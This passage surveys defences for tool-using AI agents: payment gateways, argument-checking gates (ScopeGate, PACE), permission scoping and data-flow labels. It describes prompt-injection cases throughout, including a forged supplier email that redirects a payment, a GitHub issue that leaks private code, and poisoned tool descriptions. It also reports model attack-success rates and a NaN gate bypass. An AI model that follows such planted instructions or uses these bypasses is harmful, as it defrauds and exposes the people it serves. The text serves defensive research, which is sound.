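The limit on real payments holds only if the gateway meets several conditions:

- Every payment goes through it, and no helper has another way to reach the bank.
- It pays at most once for each key, and can report what happened to an old request.
- It enforces fences.
- It never lets a payment cost more than the amount reserved.
- It recognises the same payment when different tools describe it differently.
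- Its receipts and proofs are truthful and never contradict each other.

Some services can issue receipts but can't prove that an old request will never go through. The budget limit can still hold with such a service, but the money set aside for an unresolved payment may stay unavailable forever. If the only evidence of a payment is the agent's own report, the ledger can add up even though the bank has paid a different amount.

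If the company runs its own gateway, the bank's reply to that gateway can also get lost. The bank therefore has to recognise repeated keys or provide a reliable record of past payments. Otherwise the gateway can't safely release the money.

A hijacked helper can't exceed the budget under these conditions, but it can tie up its whole share by starting payments whose outcomes stay unknown. Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each helper can reserve and asking a person to step in when a large amount stays in quarantine for a long time.

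## Choosing what a task may do and checking each call's arguments

A gateway that accounts for every payment can still pay the wrong person. Suppose the accounts agent reads an email that claims to come from Acme Paper and gives a new bank account for an unpaid bill. The company's payment tool takes an account number, so the agent makes this call:

```
{"name": "pay_account",
 "arguments": {"account": "acct_7731", "amount": 120}}
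```

The account number is a string in the correct format, and the amount is within the limit. The agent has money left in its budget and a genuine permit for one payment. Types, budgets and ledgers would all allow the call, because none of them records who owns the account.

### What agent frameworks check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines how three sets of software for building agents handle such a call: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent may call, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular values in a call.

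LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, but they have to set it up themselves. LlamaIndex works much the same way. Stripe's toolkit also has a list of permitted actions and can use a key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and other payment details the model supplied.

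This is Hardy's problem again, because the company supplies the authority to pay and an outsider supplies the account number. Mellafe Zuvic treats this as a design choice that leaves the check to whoever builds the agent, and he doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability. He read only public code, so Stripe's own servers may apply further checks.

The missing check matters only if models make such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the harmful action as something the user's task required. The 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

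The wording of the attack had a large effect. In separate tests, Mistral Large attempted the harmful action in 2.7% of cases when the instruction was crude and in 45.9% when it seemed to be part of the task.

These figures count attempts in a sandbox, where no money could move. The threefold difference between the groups is only a rough guide, because one person wrote all the attacks, each scenario lasted a single turn, and some flagship models did badly. Even so, the difference is a reason for a company that runs its accounts agent on a cheap model to put its checks outside the model.

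### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that checks each call before the tool runs. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
function decide(call, policy):
    refuse if the tool is not in the policy
    refuse if a restricted argument is not on its approved list
    refuse if a payment is not a number between 0 and the ceiling
    refuse if the call needs an idempotency key and has none
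    allow
```

ScopeGate also refuses a call if any step produces an error. If the approved list contains only the suppliers' real bank accounts, ScopeGate refuses to pay `acct_7731`.

The ceiling applies to each call separately, and the code checks that a key is present but not that it is new. ScopeGate therefore needs a separate ledger to enforce the $500 total.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 altered calls, with changes such as invisible characters and look-alike letters, and ScopeGate refused them all. These tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a payment of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number". Comparing NaN with any ceiling gives false, so a check for amounts above the ceiling didn't catch it. In another test, a model received the reason for each refusal and could try again. It made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and all failed.

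There is less evidence that ScopeGate lets legitimate work through. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. The tests also assumed that the approved list was correct. If an employee had already added the thief's account to the list, ScopeGate would have approved the payment.

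### A narrower capability or a checked argument

The harness could prevent the bad payment in two ways. It could give the agent a capability that already names the payee, like the `payAcme` wrapper, or it could keep a general payment tool and check the account number in each call:

```
payAcme.pay(120)                 // the capability fixes the payee
pay_account("acct_7731", 120)    // a gate has to check the payee
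```

With the narrower capability, an attacker has no account number to change, and nobody can forget to check one. If the agent passes `payAcme` to a helper, the limit goes with it, whereas a gate would need a way to determine which rules apply to the helper. There's also no risk that the gate and the tool interpret the same text differently.

A general tool is more convenient when there are many possible values. A company with 200 suppliers would need 200 capabilities like `payAcme`, and would have to create another for each new supplier. With a gate, it could use the supplier list it already has.

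Some values are unknown when the task begins. If the director asks the agent to reply to whoever sent invoice 4411, the address is in an email that nobody has opened yet. A gate could require the recipient to match the sender of that email. Or the harness could open the email itself and create a capability that replies only to its sender. Either way, trusted code must decide which part of the email may supply the address.

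Neither method stops Borough Print from collecting Acme's $120 by falsely claiming to handle Acme's billing. The agent may hold a genuine capability to pay Borough, and Borough's account is on the approved list. To catch the false claim, the harness has to compare the payment with something outside the email, such as the order records that `invoicePayer` uses.

### PACE

A company can list its suppliers' accounts, but not every person an agent might reasonably email. A gate can instead check where a value came from, as AgentCap does for protected arguments, or whether the user's request covers the action. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does both.

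PACE's provenance check keeps a graph of the session that links each value to the tool results it came from and the calls that used it. If a path leads from untrusted text or a secret to an unsafe action, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, which often means blocking the call.

PACE's effect check works out what a call would do, including which resource it would change and whether the change would last. PACE compares these effects with a permission that it compiles from the user's authenticated request. Text from the model or a document can't add to that permission.

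Li and colleagues tested every combination of these two checks and a third part, which can adapt or repair a call just before it runs. They used 1,167 cases from several benchmarks and one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. These are the results for three of the benchmarks:

| Parts in use | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn, tasks completed | PASB, attacks that succeeded |
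|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Provenance | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 31.0% |
| Effects | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 23.3% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Provenance and effects | 0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Provenance and adaptation | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 39.7% |
| Effects and adaptation | 0% | 66.2% | 0% | 31.7% | 0% |
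| All three | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

The provenance check by itself made the agent almost useless. On AgentDyn it found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 calls, probably because most useful actions depend on text the agent has read. The effect check blocked nearly all the attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness much less. On these three benchmarks, adding the provenance check to the other two parts blocked no further attacks.

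Adaptation mattered more for usefulness than for safety. On MCPTox, a benchmark that hides attacks in tool descriptions, the refusal rate was 99.3% with the effect check alone and 1.6% with adaptation added.

On the full versions of eight benchmarks, with three models, PACE had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. Task completion fell by no more than three percentage points compared with an undefended agent. But completion on AgentDyn halved in the smaller set of cases above, so the size of the drop depends on the mix of tasks.

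Li and colleagues also prove that PACE can cut every unsafe path in its graph, but the proof covers a stricter version than the one they tested. The low attack rates come from the tested version, which can restore a call that the provenance check blocked if the effect check approves it. It can also run a repaired call without checking it again.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

A log from a failed software test may contain the name of the file that needs fixing. An agent has to be able to use that name, but nothing in the log should count as approval of the agent's change. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a gate that makes this distinction for each field of a call.

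Trusted code can take a value from untrusted text, check it and release it for use in one field. A file path from the log could fill the `file_path` field but no other. For the accounts agent, an email could supply an invoice number this way, but the account number would have to come from the company's records.

The gate also requires authorization for a call's exact effect and for making the call. For a software patch, the gate works out which files would change and how, starting from the project's current version. Applying the same patch to a different version needs a new authorization. Permission to make the call works only once, and a ledger marks it as used before the action begins. All these authorizations contain a fingerprint of the same action, so an attacker can't combine permission for one payment with the account number from another.

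Santos-Grueiro tested the system in 720 episodes of AgentDojo and 400 coding episodes, and no unauthorized value, effect or call got past the gate. That is what a gate with these rules should achieve if its code works. The coding results are more informative about its usefulness:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| Software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
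| Nothing authorized the proposed effect | 61 |
| Authorized action ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

The gate withheld authorization in only 61 of the 169 failures. It doesn't check whether an effect is desirable, so someone still has to write code to determine which patches or payments are acceptable.

### Who writes the limits

A person could write the accounts agent's policy by hand, because its job is much the same every day and the company already knows its suppliers. An assistant that books travel in the morning and edits spreadsheets in the afternoon would need a different policy for each task, and few users would write them.

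MiniScope works out the permissions from the agent's plan. It uses OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as Gmail offer, each of which covers a group of operations. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have several scopes that could authorize them, so the best choice for one operation may not be the best for the whole plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat this as an optimization problem. If xₛ is 1 when the solver chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, the solver should

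minimize Σ cost(s) · xₛ

while making sure that at least one chosen scope covers each planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

The solver is better at this than a language model. When Zhu and colleagues gave models the same job, proprietary models found the best answer in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Developers also make mistakes. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations when its listed actions needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although its interface labelled it read-only.

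MiniScope asks the user to approve any new scope. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope doesn't limit arguments, so permission to send Slack messages covers every recipient, and permission to make payments would cover every payee.

Progent can limit arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write rules from the user's request, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver checks whether

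A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies a policy update automatically if the new policy is no broader than the old one. Otherwise the update needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, and Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Li and colleagues got worse results when they ran Progent on other benchmarks. On PASB, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 62.5% to 80% of the time with Progent, compared with 85% to 97.5% without a defence. On MCPTox, attacks succeeded 8.8% to 46.4% of the time with Progent. This may be partly because the model that writes Progent's policies reads the tool descriptions, where MCPTox hides its attacks. Li and colleagues were testing Progent as a rival to PACE, so a test by a third group would be useful.

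*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) sets limits for each MCP server instead of each task. It runs the server in a container with a manifest that lists the kinds of access the server needs. The user then approves particular folders or web addresses. In one example, a server advertised as looking up places on Google Maps secretly contacts an attacker's address instead, and AgentBound would block that connection. But a payment server needs to contact the bank, and AgentBound can't check whether a payment is going to the right account.

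A model can draft the manifest from the server's code. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the developers of 96 popular servers, and those who responded judged 80.9% of them correct without changes.

| Method | Source of the limits | Narrowest limit | Measured accuracy | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | A developer | Individual arguments | In Shi and colleagues' test on the ASB benchmark, no attacks succeeded, compared with 3.9% for model-written rules | Writing and updating the rules |
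| MiniScope | A solver, from the agent's plan | Groups of operations | Lowest-cost scopes for the plan | Confirming 18–60% of simulated requests |
| Progent | A model, from the user's request | Individual arguments | 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded | Approving 6% of policy updates |
| AgentBound | A model, from the server's code | Folders and web addresses | 80.9% of manifests correct | Approving the specific access |

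The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A company could also combine the methods, for example by using AgentBound to contain the payment server and hand-written rules to control who gets paid.

### More than one smallest grant

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested whether each task has one smallest set of permissions, as least privilege seems to imply, using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. One set is smaller than another if it allows only some of the other's operations. Often neither of two sufficient sets is smaller, because each allows an operation that the other doesn't.

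For example, an agent can read the details of a BigQuery database project with either of these permissions:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

MiniScope's cost rule would favour `bigquery` because it allows fewer operations. A company that worries more about unwanted changes might prefer the other.

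Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft's table and 3.2% of those in Google's. He generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real work could differ.

Six frontier models then made 1,708 choices from lists of sufficient grants, with instructions to take as little extra authority as possible. They chose a minimal grant, meaning that no other grant on the list was strictly smaller, 99% of the time. But in 22.1% of cases, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This is more useful than a single request to "allow access", but it gives the approver more to read.

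### When the model writes its own limits

If the same model reads the emails and writes the policy, one malicious email can cause it to add `acct_7731` to the list of approved accounts and then pay that account. The gate allows the payment because the account is on the list.

Mellafe Zuvic concludes that no part of the policy should come from a model, even indirectly or in advance. This would rule out Progent. It would also rule out using a supplier list that another agent had compiled from last month's emails, a case a company might easily overlook.

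A less strict approach is to have the model propose limits before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Progent generates its first policy from the user's request. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a similar method for coding agents in which a model predicts the access it will need before it sees any repository text or tool output. The host software checks the prediction and uses it to set the maximum access for the whole task, including any work the agent delegates. The prediction may still include too much access, but text in the repository can't influence it.

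This protection can fail when a user pastes an email or web page into their request, because any attacker's text in it reaches the model before the model writes the policy. MiniScope has a related weakness. Its solver finds the smallest permission for the agent's plan, but the plan comes from a model that an attacker may have steered. If text in an email leads the agent to plan to delete messages, the solver correctly determines that the plan needs permission to delete, and only the user can notice that something is wrong.

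Progent's solver likewise protects the user only if someone sometimes refuses an expansion. In the test that produced the 1.0% figure, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver stopped nothing and the low rate depended on the model writing sensible rules. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but a researcher checking rules in an experiment is probably more attentive than an employee who sees such requests every day.

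A powerbox avoids the circularity because the user's own choice grants the access.

### Harm from combining permitted actions

Checking each call separately can miss an attack spread over several calls. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes such an attack on the MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues reported in a public project. One report contains instructions to read all the project author's other projects and add what the agent finds to the public project's description. The agent reads a private project and publishes its contents.

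The user's key allows all of those calls. An agent may need to read private projects for one task and edit a public description for another, so removing either permission could block legitimate work.

Ntousakis's system, SAMOS, has a gateway that labels each tool's data as high or low in confidentiality and keeps a label for the session. Once the agent has read the public reports, the gateway blocks it from reading a private project. This stops the leak, but it would also stop a legitimate task that needed to read both. A single GitHub tool can read public and private projects, so developers must either have it report which kind it read or split it in two. Ntousakis tested the design on this one attack and says its main limitation is the need to label every tool by hand.

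*ChainCaps* (2026) attaches permissions to the data instead of the session. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps only the permissions that both had. If D(x) is the set of places where x may go, then roughly

D(summary of x and y) = D(x) ∩ D(y).

An agent could still send Acme a summary of Acme's own invoices after reading the payroll. But if Acme's invoices may go only to Acme and the payroll only to the director, the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of both. The rule covers only data flows that the software can track, which don't include a model reading a salary and later restating it in different words.

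Another approach is to forbid dangerous combinations of tools in advance. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes combining such prohibitions with a ceiling for each job role and a classifier that estimates what the current task needs. The dangerous combinations are hard to find because an agent with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

The tools may also belong to different agents. If one agent can read the director's mail and another can write to suppliers, a message between them is enough to leak the mail. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing the permissions of all a company's agents together before deploying them, so that developers can find such combinations and add approval steps or remove permissions.

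### Tasks that reveal their needs as they go

Some requests don't contain enough information to set a precise limit. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read those emails and post the summary. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The to-do list and the malicious instruction both reach the agent as text in an email.

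An agent could start with very little access and request more at each step. Xu simulated this for 23,448 sequences of operations on Google services. When the agent took the narrowest permission at each step, its total access was as small as possible for the whole sequence in about 99% of cases. Asking step by step therefore adds little unnecessary access, at least with Google's scopes, but someone still has to decide whether each request is genuine.

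Refusing every request for more access would be safe, but it would prevent the agent in Alice's case from finishing its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that tests of least privilege should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. MiniScope's and Progent's tests include some of these measures but use different tasks, so it's hard to tell which system burdens its users less for the same protection.

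The accounts agent could settle most invoices by matching them to orders and send a person only the exceptions, such as a new supplier or a changed bank account. The approval request should show where the new value came from. Unlike "Allow payment?", the request "Pay $120 to acct_7731, an account that appears only in an email received today" gives the person a reason to phone Acme. But if the company often buys without placing an order, many invoices will need a person's approval, and the agent may save little work.
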